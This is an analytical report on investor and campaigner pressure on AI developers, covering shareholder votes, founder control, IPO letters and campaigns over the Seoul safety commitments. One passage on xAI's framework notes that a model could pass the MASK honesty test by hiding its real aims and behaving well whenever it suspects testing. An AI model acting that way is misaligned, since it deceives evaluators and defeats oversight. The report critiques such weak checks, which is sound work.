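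Many of the departures probably happened because American politics had turned against investors who press companies on social issues. A related group, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, had more than 140 member banks at its peak. According to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*, the big American banks left under sustained pressure from Republicans, others followed, and the remaining members voted in 2025 to close the alliance.

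Working together also carries legal risks. In the United States, investors who agree to act jointly to influence a company may have to disclose this publicly, and competition law leaves some uncertainty about what they may coordinate. Dimson and colleagues point out that British and European rules are more permissive. When members began to leave, Climate Action 100+ stressed that each investor decides for itself how to vote and whether to engage with a company. That may protect members from accusations of collusion, but it also limits how far they can share the work and threaten a company jointly, and much of the benefit of joint dialogue seems to come from doing so. Investors who wanted to press AI developers together would face the same difficulty.

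Climate Action 100+ was still operating on 30 April 2026, when it announced a simpler version of its benchmark and a partnership with the World Benchmarking Alliance, which also convenes the investor coalition on ethical AI (Climate Action 100+, 2026).

### ExxonMobil's lawsuit

In early 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over their shareholder proposal instead of asking the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude it. The investors had asked the oil company to set medium-term targets for cutting its emissions, including those from the use of its products. ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"* reported that by late May the case was continuing against Arjuna alone, even though Arjuna had promised never to file such a proposal at ExxonMobil again. A federal judge dismissed the case in June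 because Arjuna's promise had left nothing to decide.

ExxonMobil thus got rid of the proposal without winning in court. Filing a proposal is one of the milder forms of pressure, yet the company reacted more aggressively than most companies do to a boycott. The threat of legal costs could deter small investors from filing elsewhere, including at AI developers, where Arjuna was leading proposals on misinformation that same spring. But this is one case, and the study by McDonnell and colleagues found little sign that shareholder proposals generally made companies less receptive.

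### The closure of Investors for Paris Compliance

Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, spent five years pressing banks and other large companies to keep their net-zero promises. In May 2026 it announced it was closing. "We found that this approach only works at the margins," it wrote, as Raimonde reports. Renaud Gignac, a senior adviser, said big companies were hard to move and there had even been setbacks, according to CityNews' *Climate advocacy group calls out financial watchdogs on 'voluntary approach' failures* (2026). He wanted securities regulators to take over, with compulsory reporting and closer monitoring.

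The group's experience is relevant to AI because the group asked companies only to keep promises they had already made. Having made a promise did not make the banks much more willing to bear its cost. *Shutting the door*, by Collapse2050, quotes a passage of the group's final report in which banks and investors explained that they would keep making decisions they knew to be bad for the climate, because otherwise their competitors would. AI developers give the same reason for not slowing down alone. If the banks meant it, separate talks with each of them were unlikely to succeed, however well the group conducted them, and the campaigners needed a joint agreement or a law.

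Gina Pappano, an opponent of the group, has another explanation. She runs InvestNow, which files proposals urging Canadian banks to keep financing oil and gas. In *Canada's banks are finally turning against the net-zero activists*, she suggests that the group closed because Canadians had become more worried about jobs and the cost of living, and she notes that Scotiabank and the Royal Bank of Canada had dropped net-zero pledges. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak economy makes a voluntary promise more expensive to keep and critics easier to ignore.

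The closure shows that the group judged its own results to be poor, but the banks might have dropped their pledges sooner without its work.

Because of the free-rider problem, a small group of campaigning investors can even displace some of the pressure it hopes to add. In Corporate Knights' *Why this investor advocate quit filing oil and gas shareholder proposals*, an advocate explains that the proposals had given large Canadian investors an excuse to do nothing, because somebody else was already acting.

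*What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a report written for investors, similarly argues that investors can amplify good government policy but can't make up for its absence. An investor who asks a major AI developer to keep to its published safety framework can at least cite California's law, whereas the Canadian group mostly had no such law to cite.

### Voting against selling

Investors who fail to persuade a company must decide whether to keep voting for change (voice) or sell their shares (exit). Dimson and colleagues note that Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argued in 2022 that voice is more effective at making companies behave responsibly, and that Berk and van Binsbergen reached the same conclusion in 2025.

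Voting can work even if shareholders are only slightly altruistic. Suppose a change would cost a company $100 million and spare the public $300 million of harm. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would lose $10,000 if the change went through. The shareholder's vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and in that case the choice is between keeping $10,000 and preventing $300 million of harm to others. Many people would give up the money.

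If the same shareholder sells, somebody who doesn't care about the harm can buy the shares, and the company can carry on as before. Selling changes what the company does only if enough people sell to lower its market value by more than the change would cost. If the change would cost a $10 billion company $100 million, the share price would have to fall by more than 1% and stay down. But every fall makes the shares a better bargain for buyers who care only about profit, and their purchases push the price back up.

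Very large investors may also have a selfish reason to vote for the change. A pension fund that owns 0.01% of every company would lose $10,000 from the change, but if the $300 million of harm fell on other companies in its portfolio, it would save $30,000. Dimson and colleagues call such investors universal owners and think this explains why they engage with companies on social issues.

The case for voice depends on whether shareholders can win a vote and whether the company acts on the result. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are not binding, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2024, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all agreed. Selling shares does not solve this problem, because a founder with a majority can also ignore a modest fall in the share price. Investors have more influence before they buy, when a company needs new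 money and they can still set conditions.

There is also some evidence against both withdrawing money from polluting companies and staying to persuade them, though it concerns banks as lenders, not shareholders. According to The Japan Times (2024), a study that the European Central Bank published in 2024 cast doubt on whether banks' voluntary climate commitments reduced the emissions they finance, whichever approach the banks took.

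## Shareholder votes and investor letters at AI companies

Investors have been trying to influence AI companies through shareholder votes and letters since late 2023. For most of that time, the only leading developers where they could vote were Meta and Google DeepMind, the latter through its parent company, Alphabet. They also filed proposals at Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI products and have invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Outside investors gained votes at more of the developers when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic did the same in November, though the founders kept control of both companies.

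### Votes on AI since 2023

In an early vote on 7 December 2023, Microsoft shareholders considered a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI. Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented the proposal. It won 21% of the vote (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*).

Arjuna Capital led that proposal and similar ones at Meta and Alphabet the following spring. Both boards recommended that shareholders vote against them. Meta called the requested report "unnecessary" because of its existing work on responsible AI, and Alphabet cited its risk frameworks and pre-launch testing. The proposal had asked Meta to explain how it would measure whether such work was effective, so describing the work did not really answer it.

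Average support for AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of these proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. They covered subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination, advertising, the sources of training data, and data centres' energy use.

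Glass Lewis describes no proposal in which shareholders asked a company to test its models for dangerous abilities or to withhold one from release. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a request for the safety commitments that most campaigners want.

### What founder control does to the count

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, with the founders' special shares carrying ten votes each, more than other investors' shares. At the time of the 2026 meetings, founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, while owning less than 20% of either company's economic value. A proposal they opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it, with 47.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta.

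The recorded results therefore understate how many outside investors want a change. If v is the recorded support and i is the founders' share of the votes, the support among outside votes is

v / (1 − i)

This assumes that every vote is cast and that the founders oppose the proposal. The AI proposal with the most outside support in 2026 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative American group. It asked the companies to assess the risks of using data unethically or improperly to develop their AI. It got 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, or about 26% of the outside vote at each company (12.3 / 47.1 and 10.2 / 39.2).

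| 2026 proposal | Company | Recorded support | Share of outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights for all shares | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Equal voting rights for all shares | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Risks of improper AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Risks of improper AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
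| Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Audit committee oversight of AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Amazon is a rough check on this method because no founder has a majority of the votes there. The climate proposal got 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, more than twice its recorded support at Alphabet or Meta but close to its share of outside votes at both companies.

Some shareholders don't vote. If the founders cast all their votes and other shareholders cast 85% of theirs, estimated outside support for the data proposal at Alphabet rises from 26% to about 29%. The estimates would be too high if some of the founders' votes supported a proposal or were not cast.

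About two-thirds of outside votes supported equal voting rights, while about a quarter supported the most popular AI proposal. Outside investors evidently care more about their own power than about the risks of AI, or at least find requests about voting rights easier to judge. Their large majority did not change the voting structure at either company. But equal voting would have taken control away from the founders, which is about the largest concession anyone could ask of them. A smaller request with the same support might get further, because executives have some interest in staying on good terms with the other owners.

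### Why support fell

The fall in average support from 9.8% to 7.6% probably has more to do with less popular proposals reaching the ballot than with investors changing their minds. Support changed little for proposals that shareholders voted on in both years. Support for the data proposal went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and support for the climate proposal at Amazon slipped from 20.1% to 18.4%.

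One of these was a proposal for Amazon to set up a council to represent workers' views on AI. Glass Lewis puts support for it at 0.001%, so either almost nobody but the filers voted for it or the figure is a misprint. If there were ten AI proposals that year, leaving this one out would raise their average support from 7.6% to 8.4%.

Average support also depends on which companies receive the proposals. If 26% of outside votes supported every AI proposal, the recorded result would be 26% at a company without founder control and about 10% at Meta. The average would be 18% if half the proposals were at each company, but 14% if three quarters were at Meta, even though no investor had changed their mind.

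These effects may also explain part of the much larger fall between 2024 and 2025, but investors were becoming less receptive too. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents research by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. ISS found that support for AI proposals had declined along with support for environmental and social proposals in general. The decline was smaller for AI proposals, apart from a few on environmental subjects. ISS counted proposals at companies across the United States, which may be why it found a smaller fall than Glass Lewis did at three companies.

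Glass Lewis thinks that investors expect more of directors on AI than they used to, but that they will not overrule a board unless a proposal's filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It also advises shareholders how to vote, so it is partly explaining decisions it influenced.

Settlements could lower the average as well, because they keep popular requests from reaching a vote.

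If investors have lost interest in AI risks, executives can safely ignore a polite private letter on the subject. If the problem is instead how filers write their proposals, better proposals would again be a threat to executives who ignore such a letter. The steady results for the data proposal favour the second explanation, at least since 2025.

### Keeping proposals off the ballot

Companies used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to leave a proposal off the ballot, and SEC staff sometimes refused. Before Apple's meeting in February 2024, the SEC ruled that Apple could not stop its shareholders from voting on a proposal about AI and workers.

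In November 2025 the SEC announced that it was withdrawing from this role for the coming season, so companies could notify it that they were excluding a proposal without waiting for its view. Glass Lewis found that this did not lead to a large increase in exclusions at the three companies it studied. Alphabet filed one notice in 2026, the same as the year before, and Meta filed none, down from two.

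The change seems to have mattered more at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. At the 2025 rate, two or three would have. The SEC's absence may not explain the whole difference, because Amazon may have picked only its strongest cases and some filers may have withdrawn in return for an agreement.

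Founder control may be one reason Alphabet and Meta made so little use of their new freedom to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, since their founders have enough votes to defeat any proposal.

A company that can cancel a shareholder vote on its own authority has less reason to agree to an investor's private request. The investor can still sue, but that costs far more than filing a proposal, and small investors had already seen ExxonMobil sue Arjuna Capital. Large shareholders can also threaten to vote against directors who exclude too many proposals, though this works better at Amazon than at Meta.

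### Who oversees AI at Alphabet

In October 2025, Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from the duties of its Audit and Compliance Committee. The Canadian non-profit SHARE objected that no committee was now clearly responsible for these risks. SHARE, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension filed a proposal asking the board to add AI oversight to the committee's charter. SHARE (2026) pointed out that Meta and Microsoft had already made a board committee responsible for this. It also cited lawsuits over Alphabet's AI products, including a $68 million settlement of claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent.

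The proposal got 3.7% of the vote, or about 8% of outside votes. Yet SHARE had said that its private talks helped bring about similar changes at Open Text and Lightspeed. So a request that some boards accept can still do very badly in a vote. This doesn't prove that talking works better than voting, since Alphabet is much larger than either company and its founders can defeat any proposal.

Glass Lewis suggests that some investors worried about adding AI to the work of an overstretched audit committee. They may have wanted a different committee to oversee it. A proposal that let the board choose the committee might have won more votes, and would also have been easier for Alphabet to accept in private.

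A low vote can set back later dialogue. Executives can cite it as proof that their shareholders are satisfied. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may also exclude a proposal for three years if the first one on much the same subject got less than 5% of the vote. That threshold is not adjusted for founder control, so a proposal needs nearly 11% of outside votes to reach it at Alphabet and nearly 13% at Meta.

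### A coalition that asks for published principles

The World Benchmarking Alliance's investor coalition on ethical AI makes a milder request, that companies publish their AI principles. Its investors managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024, according to Mishra. Only part of that was in shares of the companies they wrote to, so the total exaggerates their voting power, but it helps explain why executives would answer their letters.

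A coalition of this size also eases the free-rider problem by spreading the cost, and its civil society partners can contribute knowledge of AI that fund managers often lack.

Many institutional investors now ask companies to follow international standards such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These standards give investors something more definite to ask for than "ethical AI". But Mishra also reports a worry that disclosing voluntary principles encourages superficial compliance and amounts to "marketing window dressing". Publishing principles requires little of a company, so investors could infer little from its agreement to do so about how it would respond to a request to delay a product.

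Investors can quote a company's published principles when its conduct falls short, though the company can still drop them, as Canadian banks did with their net-zero pledges.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share has the other 50.1%, and the company's seven co-founders hold it through an entity called Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the weight of that share adjusts automatically, so Anthropic can issue new Class A shares without diluting it. The founders also own Class A shares, so they have more than 50.1% of the votes if they all vote the same way.

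This control was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. The share has no fixed expiry date, but if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, it can lapse after a further 450 days.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic stock, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but in practice the founders choose them. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told DT Next that a board committee under the founders' control can also help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. He thought the recent changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

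Outside investors are thus in much the same position as at Alphabet. A proposal supported by 26% of outside votes would be recorded at about 13%. Outside investors have more influence when the founders are divided. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and if there is no majority, the share generally follows the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, and 60% of Class A votes supported it, the Class F votes would split in the same proportion and the proposal would pass.

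Investors who can't outvote the founders could therefore still win by persuading four of them or by dividing them, which makes good relationships with individual founders unusually valuable. A campaign that united the seven against investors would remove this chance, whereas at Meta one man decides regardless of how he feels about the campaign.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors got the balance wrong. But Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report on their purpose only every other year and only to shareholders, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026)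 said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

Weak shareholder rights do not necessarily make a developer less safe. The arrangements that stop a pension fund from forcing Anthropic to slow down also stop other investors from forcing it to speed up. A company that expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres will probably face more pressure to speed up. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, expects the company to choose safety over money and thinks this could deter some investors. Whether the company chooses safety depends on the founders and the trustees, since outside shareholders can't enforce either choice.

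### The New York City Comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, oversees the city's public pension funds. In October 2026 he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging the company to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine cited Amodei's own call for the industry to slow down and argued that prudence about the pace of AI should extend to "the timing of an IPO", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

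Levine's funds had about $330 billion in assets, but only about $7 million of that (roughly 0.002%) was in Anthropic, through private equity holdings, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. He also could not easily threaten to stay away from the listing, because the funds track a share index that Anthropic was expected to join. They would become shareholders automatically, without the influence that investors usually have before they buy.

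Levine's leverage was the threat of bad publicity shortly before a share sale, and that seems to have got Anthropic's attention. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported on 16 October that the company had opened a line of communication with him. The report relied on a post on X, which is weak evidence, but if it is correct, a public letter led to dialogue within about two days. An elected official who oversees $330 billion can expect a quicker reply than a protest group.

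Levine gained access, but there is no sign that he won a concession. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports that he repeated his warnings in early November. The listing went ahead that month with the founders' control intact. He accepted that a public benefit corporation could in theory help balance safety against growth, but he objected that Anthropic's version, by leaving power with the founders, "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism", as HeadTopics quotes him.

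The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, was more patient. It has long opposed founder control of this kind, and its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that the founders were "accountable to themselves". But he said the council would "wait and see" how the structure worked. Waiting keeps relations friendly, but a company has much less reason to change its voting rules once it has sold the shares.

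### SOC's letters to the banks

SOC Investment Group, which works with trade union pension funds, added to the pressure on the listing in September, when it urged Anthropic to delay because of safety concerns (Investing.com, *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). It then turned to secondary targets. SOC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists letters sent on 21 October asking Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering. The three banks are among the underwriters, which sell a company's new shares to investors. On 10 November SOC wrote to prospective investors, urging caution.

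The Rainforest Action Network had succeeded with this tactic against Boise Cascade because the timber company depended on its customers' orders. Anthropic depended much less on any one bank because it had 22 underwriters. Together they earned more than half a billion dollars in fees, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). The average was over $20 million each, and the lead banks presumably earned far more. A bank that pulled out would have lost its fee and annoyed a valuable client, and the other banks would have taken over its work.

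Bankers did complain privately about the listing, but about other things, such as short deadlines and limits on how many of them could work on it. Investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling, so the banks had little reason to fear that SOC's letters would deter buyers. A campaigner looking for secondary targets would do better with a company that the developer can't easily replace, such as a major chip supplier.

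On 5 November, *Exclusive-AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn) reported that investors doubted Anthropic could list on schedule. They thought the price was too high, and technology shares had just had their sharpest fall in a year. Voters in many states had also backed measures to limit data centres. If Anthropic had postponed, SOC and Levine could have claimed a victory, though falling share prices would have been the more likely cause. The listing went ahead, and the shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on the second.

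### SpaceX and OpenAI

xAI started out as a public benefit corporation but now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SOC asked the SEC in May 2026 to look into SpaceX's accounting and warned investors on 4 June to be careful about its coming listing. On 16 June, with the shares already trading, it questioned the company's disclosures. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote a letter objecting to Elon Musk's dominant share of the votes. None of this prevented the listing or loosened Musk's control. The criticism dealt mainly with money and governance, so it gave little indication of how SpaceX would respond to investors who asked about the safety of xAI's models.

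OpenAI is expected to list in 2027. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of its commercial arm, a public benefit corporation. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. These powers are formally a stronger check than any shareholder proposal. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would have to stop a release often share responsibility for the profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

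| Developer | Control of shareholder votes | Choice of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (through Alphabet) | Founders, 52.9% | Shareholders, in practice the founders |
| Meta | Founder, 60.8% | Shareholders, in practice the founder |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 50.1% | Trust appoints four of seven, founders' votes decide the rest |
| xAI (through SpaceX) | Elon Musk has dominant control | Shareholders, in practice Musk |
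| OpenAI | Not yet listed | OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all |

Outside shareholders can't force a decision at any of the four developers they can already invest in on the stock market. If OpenAI keeps its present structure when it goes public, buyers of its shares won't choose its directors either. An investor who wants a safety commitment from one of these companies has to persuade a few founders, trustees or foundation directors, most of whom have little to fear from losing a vote.

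### Proposals for 2027

On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group announced proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC is asking each company how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much they would need to bring in to earn a competitive return on what the company has spent. SOC says none of the four has disclosed either figure.

These requests concern shareholders' own money, so they may appeal to investors who ignore proposals about human rights. They could improve or reduce safety, because a board that sees disappointing figures might build more slowly or might release products sooner to recover its costs. Amazon could also try to exclude the proposal, as it did with seven others in 2026.

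Investors who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing can't file shareholder proposals until November 2027, because SEC rules require filers to have owned shares for at least a year. Staff and early investors who already held voting shares may be able to file sooner.

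## Campaigns that held AI developers to specific promises

Some campaigns ask an AI developer only to keep promises it has already made. These campaigns are easier to judge than a march for a pause, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the wording of the promise. The company would also find it hard to call the demand unreasonable. In 2025 campaigners tried this with xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the three companies reacted very differently.

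### The Seoul commitments and xAI's late framework

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and describe what it would do if it failed. The thresholds had to be clear enough for people to assess whether a model had crossed them. In the extreme, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

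The Midas Project launched its public tracker, with a grade for each company, on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) said that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. It also noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed serious risks such as biological weapons, and Johnston called the commitments themselves "an extraordinary step forward". He recommends this mixture of praise and pressure. If he approached any of the companies privately beforehand, neither side seems to have made it public.

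The deadline probably did more than the grades to get frameworks published. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, already included eleven companies in March 2025, a month after the tracker appeared. Some of their frameworks were much older. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates the first version of Google's framework to May 2024 and the second to 4 February 2025. In December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies, having added the chip designer Nvidia. After ten months of public grading, six of the original sixteen were still missing: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Companies may have met the deadline partly because they expected somebody to check, but the checking itself did little to get those that had missed it to publish.

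xAI is a better test of the tracker, because it published something incomplete and promised to improve it. The draft that xAI (2025) issued on the day the summit opened applied only to "future models not currently in development". Many of its thresholds read "X%", followed by an example. The company said it would release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

xAI missed that date. The Midas Project pointed this out, and the press reported it within days (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*; Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The framework that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. It is firmer than the draft in some places and weaker in others.

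| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Framework, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | xAI's current models too |
| Dangerous biology and cyber skills | Example limits on six tests | No limits on test scores, but the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Must be below 1 in 2 |
| Imminent threat of serious harm | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it thinks this is warranted |
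| System likely to cause a catastrophe | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
| Security against theft | xAI intends to add it | xAI says it has added it |

The company published the document it had promised, but the final version committed it to less in an emergency than the draft had. A campaigner who judged success only by publication would miss this difference.

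AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the August version of the framework in detail. The framework's limit on lying is based on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. A model would pass if it hid its real aims and behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Even as a measure of honesty, the limit is very loose, because it allows a model to lie in 49% of cases. People can at least assess whether a model has crossed the limit, as the Seoul text required, but crossing it reveals little about severe risks.

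AI Lab Watch also doubted the claim about security because xAI offered no evidence for it. A week after the framework appeared, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said an engineer had taken the company's entire code base.

xAI did not reply to this criticism. It had, however, already made a quiet change to the safety report on its Grok 4 model that it published with the framework. The first version credited some of the outside testing to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. Within two days xAI had deleted the institute's name, while still claiming that outside tests showed that the model's hacking abilities fell short of a human professional's. AI Lab Watch did not know the reason. It may have been innocent, but readers could no longer tell who had done the tests.

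The Midas Project was one of several sources of pressure on xAI that summer. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and safety researchers at rival developers publicly criticised it. European Union rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and just before then xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for a written framework. These events were much closer to 20 August than the missed deadline was.

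The next version shows clearer signs of legal pressure. xAI (2025) dated it 31 December, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, and renamed it a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the law's term. It also cites national and international standards for managing risk, and the law requires developers to explain how they use such standards. The tracker may have made xAI's delay more embarrassing, but it probably did little more.

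### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

Google, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all free users. It published no safety results. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental", and that Google had run safety tests. Journalists then asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but its spokesperson did not answer the question, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

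Google published a short safety report, called a model card, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Both appeared before PauseAI's protest, so any credit for these first reports belongs mostly to journalists and the experts they quoted.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out a timeline of these events and compares them with two of the Seoul commitments. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly violated the one to explain whether governments and other outsiders took part in assessing them. On 30 June its members protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands:

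1. Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should say when it will publish safety reports for future models.
3. It should name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, and say when they did their testing.

PauseAI made clear that it still eventually wanted a moratorium, but it did not ask Google for one at the protest. Keeping the existing promise would have delayed the company by a few weeks at most. PauseAI called the event its biggest protest to date, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* later estimated that about 75 people had come.

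Whether Google had broken its promise depends on how strictly one reads the text. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to consider the results of external evaluations only "as appropriate". The commitments to explain the role of outsiders and to report a model's capabilities have no deadline. Google could therefore say that it had not finished complying, though that defence is weak because a safety report mainly helps people who can read it before they start relying on the model. But because the companies had not agreed to publish on the day of release, campaigners had to argue about what the promise meant as well as about the facts.

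On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of both houses of parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories repeated the three demands and accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI gave the letter to TIME before publication, and TIME asked Google for a response.

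Google denied the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. But the spokesperson also answered the question that the company had avoided in April, saying that Google had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it and that the other testers included three specialist firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

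This is Google's clearest concession in the campaign. Google had declined to give this information to a journalist in the spring, then gave it to another when 60 politicians were also asking. Something else could explain the change, such as a different press officer or the end of a confidentiality period. But Google answered on the same day as the letter, to the outlet that had the letter, on one of the letter's three demands, and confirmed part of the criticism. The politicians' signatures probably mattered more than the protest, although PauseAI organised both.

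Google's reporting improved with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025.

| PauseAI's demand | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Report when the public gets the model | First model card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 | Separate safety report available at launch |
| Name the outside testers | Named after five months | Three firms named within about a month |
| Tell people when they tested | AISI got access only after release | AISI got access before release, according to PauseAI UK |

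The safety report was Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* linked to it on launch day. The commentator Zvi could not understand why Google had again left out the names of the outside testers. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners that had tested its models, including Gemini 3, and announced a wider partnership with AISI.

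PauseAI UK points out that AISI got early access a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but Google had shared earlier Gemini models with AISI, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse that Google would have corrected anyway. Google had also signed the EU's code of practice over the summer. Signatories normally have to give regulators a safety report by the time they release a model, and a company that has written one can publish a version of it with little extra work.

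OpenAI offers a rough comparison. It released its research tool Deep Research in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. PauseAI did not campaign against OpenAI over this delay. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because it was nearby. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it published a report the same day. If OpenAI became prompter without being targeted, something other than the London campaign may have influenced both companies. But this is only one company, and it had published same-day reports before Deep Research.

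Campaigners say they took care not to alienate Google DeepMind's staff. One PauseAI volunteer, who had given up a career in machine learning, said the campaign was about particular broken commitments and that the organisers had considered how staff would feel. That seems sensible, because a DeepMind employee who wants more time for testing can use a demand to keep a specific commitment in an internal argument, whereas a call to close the company would be useless. The same volunteer admitted having trouble getting a real two-way conversation with people at the leading developers and called this a trade-off. That is only one person's experience, and plenty of outsiders who have never protested can't get a conversation either.

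There is no sign that the campaign damaged Google's relations with other outsiders. Google expanded its work with AISI within four months of the letter, and AISI is the sort of moderate, technically expert body that opponents of campaigning expect campaigns to hurt. But AISI is part of the British government, so Google had strong reasons to cooperate with it whatever PauseAI did. An independent research group might have fared worse.

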